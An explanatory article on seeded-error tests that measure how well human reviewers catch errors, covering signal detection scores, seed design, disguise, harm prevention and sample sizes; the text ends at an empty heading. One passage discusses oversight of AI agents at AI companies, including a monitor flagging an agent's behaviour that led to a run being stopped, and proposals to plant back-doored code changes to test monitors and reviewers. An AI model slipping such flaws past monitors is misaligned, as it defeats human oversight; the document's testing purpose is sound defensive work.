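# Testing whether human overseers catch system errors by planting known ones

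## What a seeded-error test measures

A seeded-error test measures how well people catch the mistakes of a system they check. A tester plants known errors in a reviewer's ordinary workload and counts how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer is someone who can reject, correct or override what they check, such as a doctor who signs off AI-written summaries of patient visits, an engineer who approves code from an AI agent, or an airport officer who watches X-ray images of bags. Psychologists use the same method in laboratories and call a single planted item a catch trial. US regulators already require versions of the test at airport checkpoints and in clinical laboratories. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note this in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and propose similar tests for the people who oversee AI agents.

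### The missing denominator

Suppose a hospital reviewer checks summaries that an AI system writes from clinical notes. In one month she reviews 1,000 summaries, approves 980 and sends back 20, an approval rate of 98%.

That figure fits a system that made 20 errors and a reviewer who caught them all. It also fits a system that made 50 errors and a reviewer who caught 20. She may not have been reading at all: if she sent back 2% of the summaries at random, she would have caught about one of those 50 errors, and the other 19 or so summaries she returned would have been fine. Or the system may have made only two errors all month, and she missed both. The hospital's log looks the same in all four cases, because nobody knows how many errors there were to catch.

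Published error rates give a rough idea of how often errors occur. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, cites AI-written clinical summaries with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, rates low enough to go unnoticed by someone reading one summary at a time. If no summary had both faults, about 49 in every 1,000 would be faulty, and a reviewer who returned only 20 would have missed at least 29. But a hospital cannot assume that its own system has the same error rates, because these come from particular summaries.

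A little algebra shows what is missing. Call the share of outputs that contain an error (the prevalence) *p*, the share of errors the reviewer catches *H*, and the share of good outputs she wrongly rejects *F*. Her rejection rate is then

*r* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

The log supplies *r*, which is 0.02, and leaves three unknowns.

In technology-assisted review, software sorts a fixed set of legal documents into relevant and irrelevant, so a court can ask what share of the relevant ones it found. A brief drafted by a chatbot has no such set. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, treats the rate at which people catch incorrect output as the critical one. It argues that statistical methods do not carry over from document review to generated text, because each text is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a closed population. Planting errors partly answers this objection.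 A tester who plants 100 errors knows there are 100 to find, so the planted errors form a closed population. Testers still have to assume that the result carries over to natural errors, the ones the system makes by itself.

### Four outcomes and two scores

Over the following months, a tester slips 100 seeded errors into the hospital reviewer's queue, along with 400 clean cases (summaries that experts have verified are error-free). Each item has four possible outcomes.

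| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded error | Hit: 60 | Miss: 40 | 100 |
| Clean case | False alarm: 4 | Correct acceptance: 396 | 400 |

Her detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of errors she catches, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Her false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases she wrongly flags, here 4 of 400, or 1%.

With *H* and *F* known, prevalence is the only unknown left in the equation above, and it comes to about 1.7%. The system therefore made about 17 errors in the month with the 98% approval rate. She caught ten of them and passed seven, and half of the summaries she sent back had no errors.

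The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the overseer catches planted and natural errors at the same rate. If natural errors are harder to see and she catches 30% of them instead of 60%, the same log implies about 34 errors, of which she missed 24. Planting can also raise the measured catch rate, because it makes errors more common and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

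The two rates together also help distinguish two reasons a reviewer might miss an error, which neither rate can do alone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such tasks, assumes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Erroneous items give more on average, but the amounts for erroneous and correct items overlap, so she has to choose a cut-off and flag whatever lies above it. She can therefore miss an error because it looked to her like a good summary, or because it looked somewhat suspicious but she wanted more evidence before flagging it.

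Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 1% becomes −2.33. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two groups:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

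A positive c means that the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before flagging, a negative one that she flags readily. For the hospital reviewer:

d′ = 0.25 − (−2.33) = 2.58

c = −½[0.25 + (−2.33)] = 1.04

So she can tell bad summaries from good ones rather well but is reluctant to flag the bad ones. If she kept the same sensitivity and moved her cut-off to the midpoint (c = 0), she would catch about 90% of the errors and wrongly return about 10% of the good summaries. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much harm a missed error does and who has to deal with the extra returns.

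The distinction matters because a reviewer who cannot see the errors needs training or better tools, while one who sees them and lets them pass may need different instructions. It is less clear whether incentives would help. *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes one experiment in which the penalty for mistakes shifted people's criterion but not their sensitivity, and two others in which payoffs made no significant difference.

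### Why the detection rate misleads by itself

A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. So the rate cannot serve as a score unless the false-alarm rate stands beside it. (The formula for d′ breaks down at exactly 100%, where z is infinite, but someone who rejects a random 99% of all items scores 99% on both rates and has a d′ of zero.)

Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* that an anxious airport screener can reach a high hit rate by judging most bags to be dangerous, which causes long queues. As an example, they say that many screeners began to treat the smallest doubt as a threat the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hits and false alarms both rose, while the screeners' ability to tell a dangerous bag from a harmless one stayed about the same.

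A numerical model by Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, shows how large the effect can be. In the model, an organisation loses its automated checker after its staff's skills have declined. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the staff detect 21.5% of errors. When they accept a false-alarm rate of 20%, they detect 50.6%. Their skill has not changed, since the formula gives a d′ of about 0.86 in both cases, and only c changes, from 1.22 to 0.41. An auditor who looked at detection alone would conclude that the staff had become more than twice as good.

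Tests that don't measure false alarms are still common. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The best also made 512 comments, compared with 125 from the worst, and systems that caught more errors tended to comment more. Some of the extra comments may have been correct, since the original papers had uncatalogued flaws of their own. Litvak acknowledges that the test can measure recall (the detection rate) but not precision (the share of flags that are right). Until someone checks the other comments, the ranking may partly reflect how readily each system flags problems.

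d′ has weaknesses too. It rests on the assumption that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, and Hofer and Schwaninger found that their own data did not fit. They tested 62 people on X-ray images of bags, half of them containing home-made bombs, and asked for a confidence rating after each decision. The ratings let them plot hits against false alarms at many different cut-offs. Two straight lines described the result better than the smooth curve the theory predicts. They recommend reporting a second index, A′, alongside d′. It comes from the same two rates without requiring normal curves, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination; the hospital reviewer's A′ is about 0.90. The choice of index is not a formality. In their data d′ correlated with A′ at 0.75 to 0.80, about as closely as it did with the plain hit rate (0.74 to 0.78), so each of the three measures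 would have ranked the same people somewhat differently.

### Indirect signs of oversight

Most organisations have no results from seeded-error tests and rely on what their software already records, such as approval and override rates. These two rates carry the same information, and neither can be compared with the number of errors the system actually made, which is unknown. A rise in overrides may mean that the system has got worse, that reviewers have become better at spotting errors, or that they have become more nervous. An override rate near zero is a reason to look closer because reviewers may be missing errors, but a very good system would produce the same rate.

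Time per item is a little more informative at the extremes, since nobody can check a ten-page document in four seconds. Within the plausible range, it is a poor measure of how well someone checked. Hofer and Schwaninger showed each bag for either four or eight seconds, and the longer view improved detection only slightly. About 20 training sessions improved detection a great deal with no change in viewing time, so a log of viewing times would not distinguish an expert's quick look from a novice's.

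Response speed is a separate matter. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how long staff at AI companies take to review and fix a problem after an automated monitor raises it. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after 2.5 hours. These times are useful for measuring delay, but they don't show how often reviewers look at a problem and let it pass.

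Gan and Gan observe that neither including reviewers in a process diagram nor getting strong results with an automated checker running can establish that staff would recognise the relevant errors without the checker. They turn to detection tests to find out whether staff would.

The most serious alternative to planting errors is to wait for real ones to surface. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record the defects found later in AI-generated work, how severe they were, how long they took to surface, and whether a person had reviewed the output. The advantage is that these errors occurred naturally, but the count includes only defects that somebody eventually found, and the ones a reviewer misses may well be the ones everyone else misses too. The results also come late, sometimes after the defects have caused harm.

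### From radar watches to factory inspection

The idea of planting targets grew out of a wartime problem. British airmen watching radar screens on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay were missing the blips of German submarines, and they missed more the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, he built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, and found that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. He could measure the decline because he had supplied the signals himself, whereas nobody knew how many submarines had passed the real patrols.

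Later researchers who also analysed false alarms found that in many such experiments d′ held steady while the criterion rose. The watchers could still see the signals, but they became less willing to report them as the session went on.

In 1964 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often proposed mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and factory inspectors more efficient. The main purpose was to help the watchers, and measuring them was secondary. Robert Wilkinson tested the idea that year in an experiment that Reece describes. Listeners spent hour-long sessions distinguishing 0.37-second tones from 0.5-second tones against background noise. When Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals, they detected more of the real ones. They also raised more false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from a lower criterion for reporting a signal. In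 a separate experiment, Reece kept the rate of real signals constant and increased the rate of artificial ones during the session, and the usual decline in performance disappeared. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) applied the method to sonar operators, who wait for very rare targets and usually never learn how well they did.

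### Three uses of one procedure

The oldest reason for planting errors is to keep reviewers alert, which does not strictly require a score. A manager can do this by planting errors often, telling staff about the practice, and revealing each planted error as soon as the reviewer has dealt with it. These steps make the test a worse measurement, because they may raise detection above the level the same reviewers would reach on a day without planted errors.

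Judging one person is more demanding because the result may decide whether they keep their job or need training. Each reviewer has to face enough planted errors, of comparable difficulty, for the score to reflect more than luck, and enough clean cases to show how often they raise false alarms. Even a good score covers only part of the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A seeded-error test addresses the second, so someone can do well on it and still be unable to take control of a car in time.

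An organisation may instead want to test its whole review process rather than individual reviewers. Suppose an automated monitor flags 80% of seeded errors and people see only what it flags. If they recognise 60% of the errors that reach them, the process catches 48%, a figure that testing either component alone would not give. At AI companies, the main limit is often how little reaches a person. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week and that people read about 50. They therefore propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all of the agents' activity and counting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. For decisions that a company reserves for humans, such as whether to deploy a model, they propose planting flawed recommendations and counting how many the responsible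 staff override. Apollo Research has already run seeded tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published a seeded test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

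## How to design a seeded-error test

Before planting errors, a tester must decide which ones to use, what counts as catching one, how to hide them, and how to keep missed ones from harming anyone. If any of these decisions is wrong, the test still produces a score, and the tester can't detect the mistake from the score. This section again uses the example of the hospital reviewer who checks AI-written summaries of clinical notes.

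### Choosing the error classes

A summary can state the wrong dose, invent an allergy or leave one out, and a reviewer may find some of these errors more reliably than others. Gan and Gan therefore start their measurement protocol by having the organisation name the class of error it must detect, the point by which someone must detect it, and the information the reviewers will have. A test measures detection only of the classes planted, so a hospital that plants only wrong doses and finds that the reviewer catches 90% of them still doesn't know how often the reviewer would catch an invented allergy.

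The mix of error classes also affects the overall detection rate. Litvak drew up 62 types of error found in psychology papers and spread 100 planted errors evenly across them, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Suppose the hospital reviewer catches 80% of wrong doses and 20% of omissions. Her detection rate is 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. If nine in ten of the system's natural errors are omissions, her real rate is 26%. A tester with good records of past errors can weight the classes to match how often each occurs. Without such records, it is safer to report each class separately and leave out the overall rate.

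Some errors are visible only across several items. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task in which the overseer has to pick out both inaccurate and unfair outputs. An unfair output may look reasonable until someone compares it with others. For example, if a bank's AI system refuses a loan to someone with a middling credit record, the decision is defensible on its own, and the unfairness appears only when a reviewer notices that the system approves similar applicants from another group. To test whether reviewers catch this, the tester has to plant a pattern of decisions and let them compare cases.

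Gaube and colleagues use the same account, and their first condition for successful monitoring is that overseers can detect the relevant cues. A tester should therefore make sure that the material reviewers see contains those cues. A reviewer who sees a summary but not the notes behind it cannot find a plausible wrong dose, however careful she is, so her low score reflects a fault in the workflow.

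### Omissions

Omissions should be a separate class of seeded error because they leave no incorrect text for the reviewer to notice. The reviewer can find a missing allergy only if she knows, or looks up, what the summary should contain. Omissions are also common. The published error rates for clinical summaries cited earlier were higher for omissions than for hallucinations. Software engineers have long distinguished omissions from incorrect content. *Software Quality* (Pfleeger, 1998) describes an IBM classification scheme in which developers record whether each fault involves something missing or something incorrect.

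Litvak pooled the comments of every AI reviewer in the benchmark and found that they covered 93 of the 100 planted errors. The seven they missed were all deletions, so the pooled systems would have had a perfect score on inserted mistakes alone. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a plan filed before the study) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Seven errors are few, and the reviewers were machines, so the result doesn't show how people would do.

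Showing that a deletion is an error takes longer than deleting the sentence, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. The hospital should count a deletion as a seed only if clinicians agree that whoever treats the patient next would need the missing fact.

### Finding realistic errors

The most realistic seeds are errors the system has made. Pfleeger suggests drawing them from the records of similar past projects, but warns that projects that look alike may differ in unexpected ways. Records also contain only errors somebody noticed, so seeds taken from them will tend to be easier to find than the errors still hidden in the system's output. Seeds from old records also go out of date when a new version of the system makes different errors.

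The alternative is to edit good outputs. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used both approaches to build five datasets for research on overseeing AI. For the medical dataset, they collected natural errors by choosing 319 exam questions, 255 of which a GPT-4 model had answered wrongly, and having clinicians explain what was wrong with its reasoning. For a dataset of difficult science questions, a GPT-4 model drafted solutions that argued for a wrong answer. Experts, most of them with PhDs, then tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, and changed 165 of the 198 drafts.

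Errors drafted by a model are often unusable without editing. For their mathematics dataset, Recchia and colleagues had a model corrupt 187 expert solutions, but kept only 95 questions after manual review. Some of the original solutions had mistakes or lacked detail, and in other cases the model had not produced a reasonable error. Four of the remaining corrupted solutions still reached the right answer, so a reviewer who checked only the final line would have passed them.

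Planted errors can be too easy or too hard. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the AI models quickly found them, and it took several rounds to produce harder ones. For their programming dataset, Recchia and colleagues kept only bugs that a GPT-4 model had failed to spot. Such bugs are useful for studying hard cases, but a test made of them would understate how often the same model catches ordinary bugs.

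### Having others judge the errors

Someone other than the person who wrote a seed has to confirm that it is an error, because experts disagree more often than a tester might expect. Recchia and colleagues had two doctors mark every sentence in a set of AI-written arguments about surgery. Both doctors found fault with 598 of the 2,383 sentences, and neither did with 1,306. They disagreed about the other 479, a fifth of the total, so a tester who used one doctor's opinion as the answer key would have marked the other doctor wrong on all of them.

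The medical exam questions had the same problem. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but on 97 of the 319, neither of the two who answered chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable and excluded them from their results, which is a sensible rule for any disputed seed. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and concedes that a few may be wrong.

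Clean cases need the same scrutiny, because they may contain errors that nobody planted. When experts reviewed 191 supposedly correct science solutions for *FindTheFlaws*, they revised or rewrote 45. In the programming dataset, annotators found problems in 323 of 648 AI-written explanations that had reached the right conclusion. If testers label such items clean, they will score a reviewer who spots a real flaw as raising a false alarm, which penalizes the best reviewers most.

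Clean and seeded cases should also look alike. If an editor has reworked every seeded summary and none of the clean ones, reviewers may learn to recognise the editor's style. One remedy is to have the same editor make harmless changes to the clean cases.

### What counts as a catch

Noticing an error, rejecting the output and correcting the error are separate outcomes. The hospital reviewer may notice a wrong dose but approve the summary because she is behind schedule. She may reject the summary for clumsy wording without noticing the wrong dose, or she may notice it and replace it with another wrong one.

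The detection rate should count a seed as caught only when the reviewer rejects the output and identifies the planted error. Noticing an error without rejecting the output does not protect the patient, and the tester usually cannot observe it. Counting every rejection would include reviewers who rejected the output for the wrong reason and may well accept the next bad one. Recchia and colleagues point out that research on AI oversight has mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they find the actual flaw.

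The tester should report correction separately from detection, since Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring and intervention as different processes. Suppose the reviewer rejects 60 of 100 seeded summaries, names the planted error in 50 and repairs 40 of those properly. Her detection rate is 50%, and her correction rate among detected errors is 80%. The tester should check the other ten rejections for natural errors she may have found. However, the tester should use all 60 rejections to calculate d′, because false alarms are rejections of clean cases, which have no planted error to name.

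People who used to do a task themselves may find it hard to check work without also correcting it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. Most started regrading every answer, and later said that this was inefficient and that they could not have finished. When the participants designed a better interface, one group separated finding errors from fixing them. In a timed test, a reviewer who stops to rewrite things may never reach the later seeded errors. The tester should therefore log which items she opened, because an error she never read calls for a different remedy from one she read and approved.

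The scoring rules also have to cover reviewers who don't give a definite answer. The Houston Forensic Science Center mixes mock cases into its examiners' real work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 of these cases, in which examiners judged whether the same gun had fired different bullets or cartridge cases. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 comparisons, including 106 of the 143 in which the items came from different guns.

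The laboratory accepts inconclusive answers because the standards of the field allow them when the marks are too poor, and because it had made some comparisons hard on purpose. The examiners made no errors under its rules, but they would have recognised 26% of the different-gun pairs if only definite answers counted. A hospital that lets reviewers refer a doubtful summary to a colleague should likewise decide how to score referrals before it sees any results, and report the number of referrals whichever rule it chooses.

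### The seeding rate

Houston began in 2015 with four mock samples in its toxicology section. By 2018 it was aiming for mock cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework, a rate it chose to build up enough results to calculate error rates without overloading the analysts. That meant about 30 mock drug cases a month but only one firearms case, so the firearms results took five and a half years to collect.

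If a test has too few seeds, the score depends largely on chance. Adding too many takes up time that reviewers need for real work and makes errors more common than usual, which changes how people search for them. Seeds that arrive close together can also be easier to recognise. Early in the Houston programme, a staff member unknowingly put several mock blood samples with nearly consecutive case numbers into the same rack, and the analyst soon recognised them. The laboratory now allows one mock sample per rack of 30 and spreads deliveries over more days.

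### Hiding the seeds

Reviewers who know which items are tests give them special treatment. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a study in which the US Centers for Disease Control sent clinical laboratories both open and disguised tests. Most of the laboratories scored perfectly on the open tests but at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. They had given the open samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory.

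Hiding the seeds doesn't require hiding the programme. Houston told its analysts in advance that mock cases would arrive and why, but not which ones they were. It also had to make the whole case convincing, down to the paperwork. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a separate quality division prepared each one:

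- Staff invented a suspect, an address and an offence, and took a genuine case number from the police system so that it would fit the date.
- Police officers let the laboratory submit requests in their names, and staff told the officer afterwards in case an analyst called with a question.
- The evidence went through the police property room and got the same barcodes and packaging as real evidence.
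- Vendors supplied blood with a known alcohol concentration, while the police supplied drugs and guns that they were about to destroy.

From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 mock cases. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 (about 6%) as mock cases. They recognised 31 of 284 completed drug cases, but only 13 of 381 in toxicology. These counts leave out any cases that analysts suspected but didn't report.

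Small details gave the test cases away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Bullets fired into a water tank looked too clean, so the firearms manager started using other targets, including, once, a cow's liver. A fingerprint analyst noticed prints in odd places on a tool and remarked that "no one holds a crowbar like this". Police examiners in the Netherlands recognised three of 21 hidden firearms tests because each request mixed cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual in real requests.

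Reviewers may recognise a planted AI summary by an odd timestamp, the lack of the usual link to the patient's notes, or a style slightly different from the system's normal one. The hospital would then be measuring how well they recognise tests, and its detection rate would be too high.

### Keeping a missed seed from doing harm

A seeded error that the reviewer misses must not reach anyone who would act on it. The hospital could use invented patients or copies of finished cases, and have its software withdraw each seed once the reviewer has decided. It should test the withdrawal step before planting any seeds, since one failure could put a wrong dose in a real patient's record.

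The Houston laboratory worried most about the databases that police use to link crimes. Its staff provided fingerprints for the mock cases, and their real prints were already in the state and federal systems. A search of those systems could have linked an employee to an invented burglary. The laboratory therefore entered the prints under false names in the local database only, and limited the fingerprint cases to property and other non-violent crimes, for which examiners search only that database. For mock shootings, it first used guns with no history in the national ballistics database. Later it kept the mock evidence out of that database and packaged it as if the police had already scanned it.

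These precautions can limit what the test covers. Houston screens DNA profiles against an internal list to keep mock profiles out of the national database, so its DNA tests cover analysis and interpretation but not the database search that would follow in a real case.

### Feedback and worn-out seeds

The tester also has to decide when to tell reviewers how they did. Immediate feedback lets them learn from a miss, but it also shows them what seeds look like and how often they appear. A tester who mainly wants to measure performance can report the results later in batches.

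Houston offers a $10 coffee-shop gift card to any analyst who correctly identifies a mock case, and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts have to explain what gave the case away, and the quality division uses their answers to improve its disguises. But Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. People who are looking for tests may examine everything more closely than they otherwise would.

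When a result is unexpected, the first thing to check is the seed. A Houston analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. Further testing confirmed the finding, and the quality division turned out to have contaminated the sample while preparing it. If the laboratory had relied on its answer key, it would have wrongly recorded an error against the analyst. Feedback can also lead to changes in the process. After a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work in one mock case, the laboratory added a third check.

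Seeds become less useful as people learn to recognise them. Houston had ten fingerprint examiners in 2019, so it could use each donor's prints for at most ten cases, one per examiner, before it needed a new donor. In its drugs section, two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample at the same time, compared their nearly identical results and realised it was a test. Litvak published all the planted errors and accepts that this ends their use as a test, though ten new papers could replace them. The hospital can check for recognition by comparing how often reviewers catch old seeds and new ones of the same class. If they catch the old ones more often, they are probably remembering them.

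### Testing with and without the automated checker

Many reviewers use an automated checker, such as software that highlights suspicious passages. A test with the checker running measures the person and the software together, so it doesn't show how much the person contributes.

Gan and Gan propose testing the same people with and without the checker, and scoring the checker by itself on the same cases. Their method uses squared d′ values, which add up when two sources of evidence are independent. The table uses the numbers from their illustration, which come from a model, not from real reviewers. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout, and the detection rate for the checker alone follows from the same formula.

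| | Detection rate | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | about 80% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| People with the checker | 91% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

Here 2.71 and 6.25 add up to 8.96, so people make full use of the checker. If people with the checker instead caught only 80% of the errors, they would be doing no better than the checker alone, even though they can catch half of the errors without it. They might be deferring to the checker, or they and the checker might be relying on the same evidence. The test measures the size of the loss but cannot separate these causes. Gan and Gan add that part of the shortfall will come from the checker itself if it gives only a pass or a fail, because that discards information a graded score would keep.

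Skills can also fade while the checker does the work. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in effort or patient mix may explain part of the fall. Repeating the unaided test at intervals would show whether a hospital's own reviewers are losing skill and how much skill they need in reserve. If they lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to help, they must start with about 1.37 times the capability the hospital requires.

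The unaided test should use the kind of cases that reviewers would face in a real breakdown. A checker may fail because the work has changed, which would leave reviewers with unfamiliar cases. Gan and Gan also recommend retesting the checker on current work, since a falling d′ can reveal, before anyone declares a fault, that it has stopped detecting errors. To avoid putting patients at risk during the unaided test, the hospital can keep the checker running out of the reviewer's sight and act on its warnings afterwards.

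### Estimating the natural errors that remain

Seeds can also help estimate how many natural errors the reviewers have missed. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method for computer programs in 1972. As Pfleeger describes it, one member of a team plants faults and the others look for as many faults as they can. If they find the same share of natural faults as of planted ones, then

natural errors ≈ natural errors found × seeds planted ÷ seeds found

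Suppose the hospital plants 50 errors in a batch of summaries, and the reviewers find 40 of them (80%) along with 12 natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to catch as the seeds, the estimate is 12 × 50 ÷ 40 = 15 natural errors, of which the reviewers missed three. But if natural errors are only half as likely to be caught, the reviewers found 40% of them, so there were 30 and they missed 18. The test results are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence about how closely the seeds resemble natural errors can show which estimate is right.

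Gan and Gan also cite DeMillo and colleagues (1978), who planted faults in programs to find out whether a set of test inputs was good enough to expose them, rather than to estimate how many natural faults remained.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, compares Mills's method to the way biologists count wild animals by tagging some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. It warns that if some errors are hard for everyone to find, the estimate will cover only the easier ones and come out too low. It proposes sorting errors by difficulty and accounting for each group separately. This fails for any group whose errors nobody finds, because the formula divides by the number of seeds found, which is then zero. The seven deletions that every system missed in Litvak's benchmark would pose this problem.

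Two reviewers working independently can produce a similar estimate without any seeds. In Pfleeger's example, one group finds 25 faults and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The first group therefore found half of the second group's faults. If its 25 faults are also half of all the faults, there are 50 in total. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to miss the same faults, and too high if they search in such different ways that their findings rarely overlap.

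Luck has a large effect on the estimate when the numbers are small. The Air Force report gives the example of a program with 100 errors, in which one person finds 20 and another finds 25. If five errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100, which is correct. If four appear on both, the estimate rises to 125, and if six do, it falls to 83.

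## How many seeded errors a test needs

Chance affects the measured detection rate and any estimate of remaining errors based on it. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run may easily catch 70% or 90% of the next 20. A tester can narrow that range only by using more errors, and natural errors are usually too rare to provide enough.

### Why waiting for natural errors fails

If a reviewer's true detection rate is *H*, the rate a tester observes over *n* errors varies around it with a standard error of √(*H*(1 − *H*)/*n*). About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. A tester who wants a margin of *L* on either side therefore needs

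*n* = 1.96² × *H*(1 − *H*) ÷ *L*²

For a detection rate near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 errors.

To find how many outputs would contain that many errors, the tester divides the number of errors by their prevalence. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) takes this step from a formula that Buderer published for medical tests. If a system makes one error per 1,000 outputs, the tester needs about 246,000 outputs. Experts would also have to check every one, because any output the reviewer approved might contain an error she missed. The hospital reviewer, who handles 1,000 summaries a month, would take more than 20 years to review them all.

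If seeds make up 2% of her workload, she will see 246 of them in about 12,300 summaries, roughly a year's work. The experts then have to verify only the seeds and the clean cases.

Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of errors needed, to about 980. Rates near 50% need the most errors. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* lists 804 cases for estimating such a rate to within 5 points if half the cases are positive, and 8,040 if one in 20 is. The number of clean cases needs a separate calculation. By the same formula, estimating a false-alarm rate near 5% to within 2 points takes about 456 of them. Researchers often don't calculate sample sizes in advance. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey of 40 articles on diagnostic accuracy in leading eye journals, only one of which reported doing so.

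### When the reviewer misses nothing

Sometimes a tester only needs to show that the detection rate is above some minimum. A reviewer whose true rate is *p* catches *n* seeds in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p*ⁿ is 0.05 or less, anyone with a true rate at or below *p* would be unlikely to catch all *n*, so a perfect run supports a rate above *p* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate above 90% takes at least 29 seeds, all of them caught, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047.

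The same reasoning works if the tester decides in advance to allow one or two misses, at the price of a longer test.

| Detection rate to support (95% confidence) | Seeds needed, no misses | Seeds needed, one miss allowed | Seeds needed, two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

NASA uses the 29-seed version to test people who inspect metal parts of crewed spacecraft. Its engineers assume that a part contains the largest crack an inspector might have missed, and calculate how long the part would last with it, so they need to know which cracks inspectors reliably find. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes the "29/29 method", in which an inspector has to find all 29 cracks of one size in specimens mixed with uncracked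 ones.

Even 29 seeded errors can be hard to supply. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs fewer cracked specimens because it uses the strength of an instrument's signal, which carries more information than a yes or no. The guidebook rules out this method for inspections that record only whether someone reported a flaw. A reviewer's decision to accept or reject a summary is the same kind of yes-or-no result.

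Catching all 29 seeded errors is strong evidence of skill, but a single miss is weak evidence against it because good reviewers often miss one. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, and one who catches 99% still fails a quarter of the time. Allowing two misses in 61 seeds raises the 95% reviewer's chance of passing to about 41%. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a weaker reviewer passes by luck. Someone who catches exactly 90% of errors passes the 29-seed test about once in 21 attempts, so if ten such people take it, there is a 38% chance that at least one passes. The tester should therefore fix the number of attempts beforehand.

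The rule of three is a shortcut that avoids calculating powers. After *n* catches and no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A reviewer who catches 100 seeds out of 100 may still miss up to 3% of such errors. Drug regulators use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as one age group. A subgroup has fewer cases, so its bound is always looser. Analysts at the Houston forensic laboratory completed 901 mock cases satisfactorily, which puts their error rate on such cases below about 0.33%. For the 284 drug cases alone, the bound is 1.1%.

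### When the reviewer misses some

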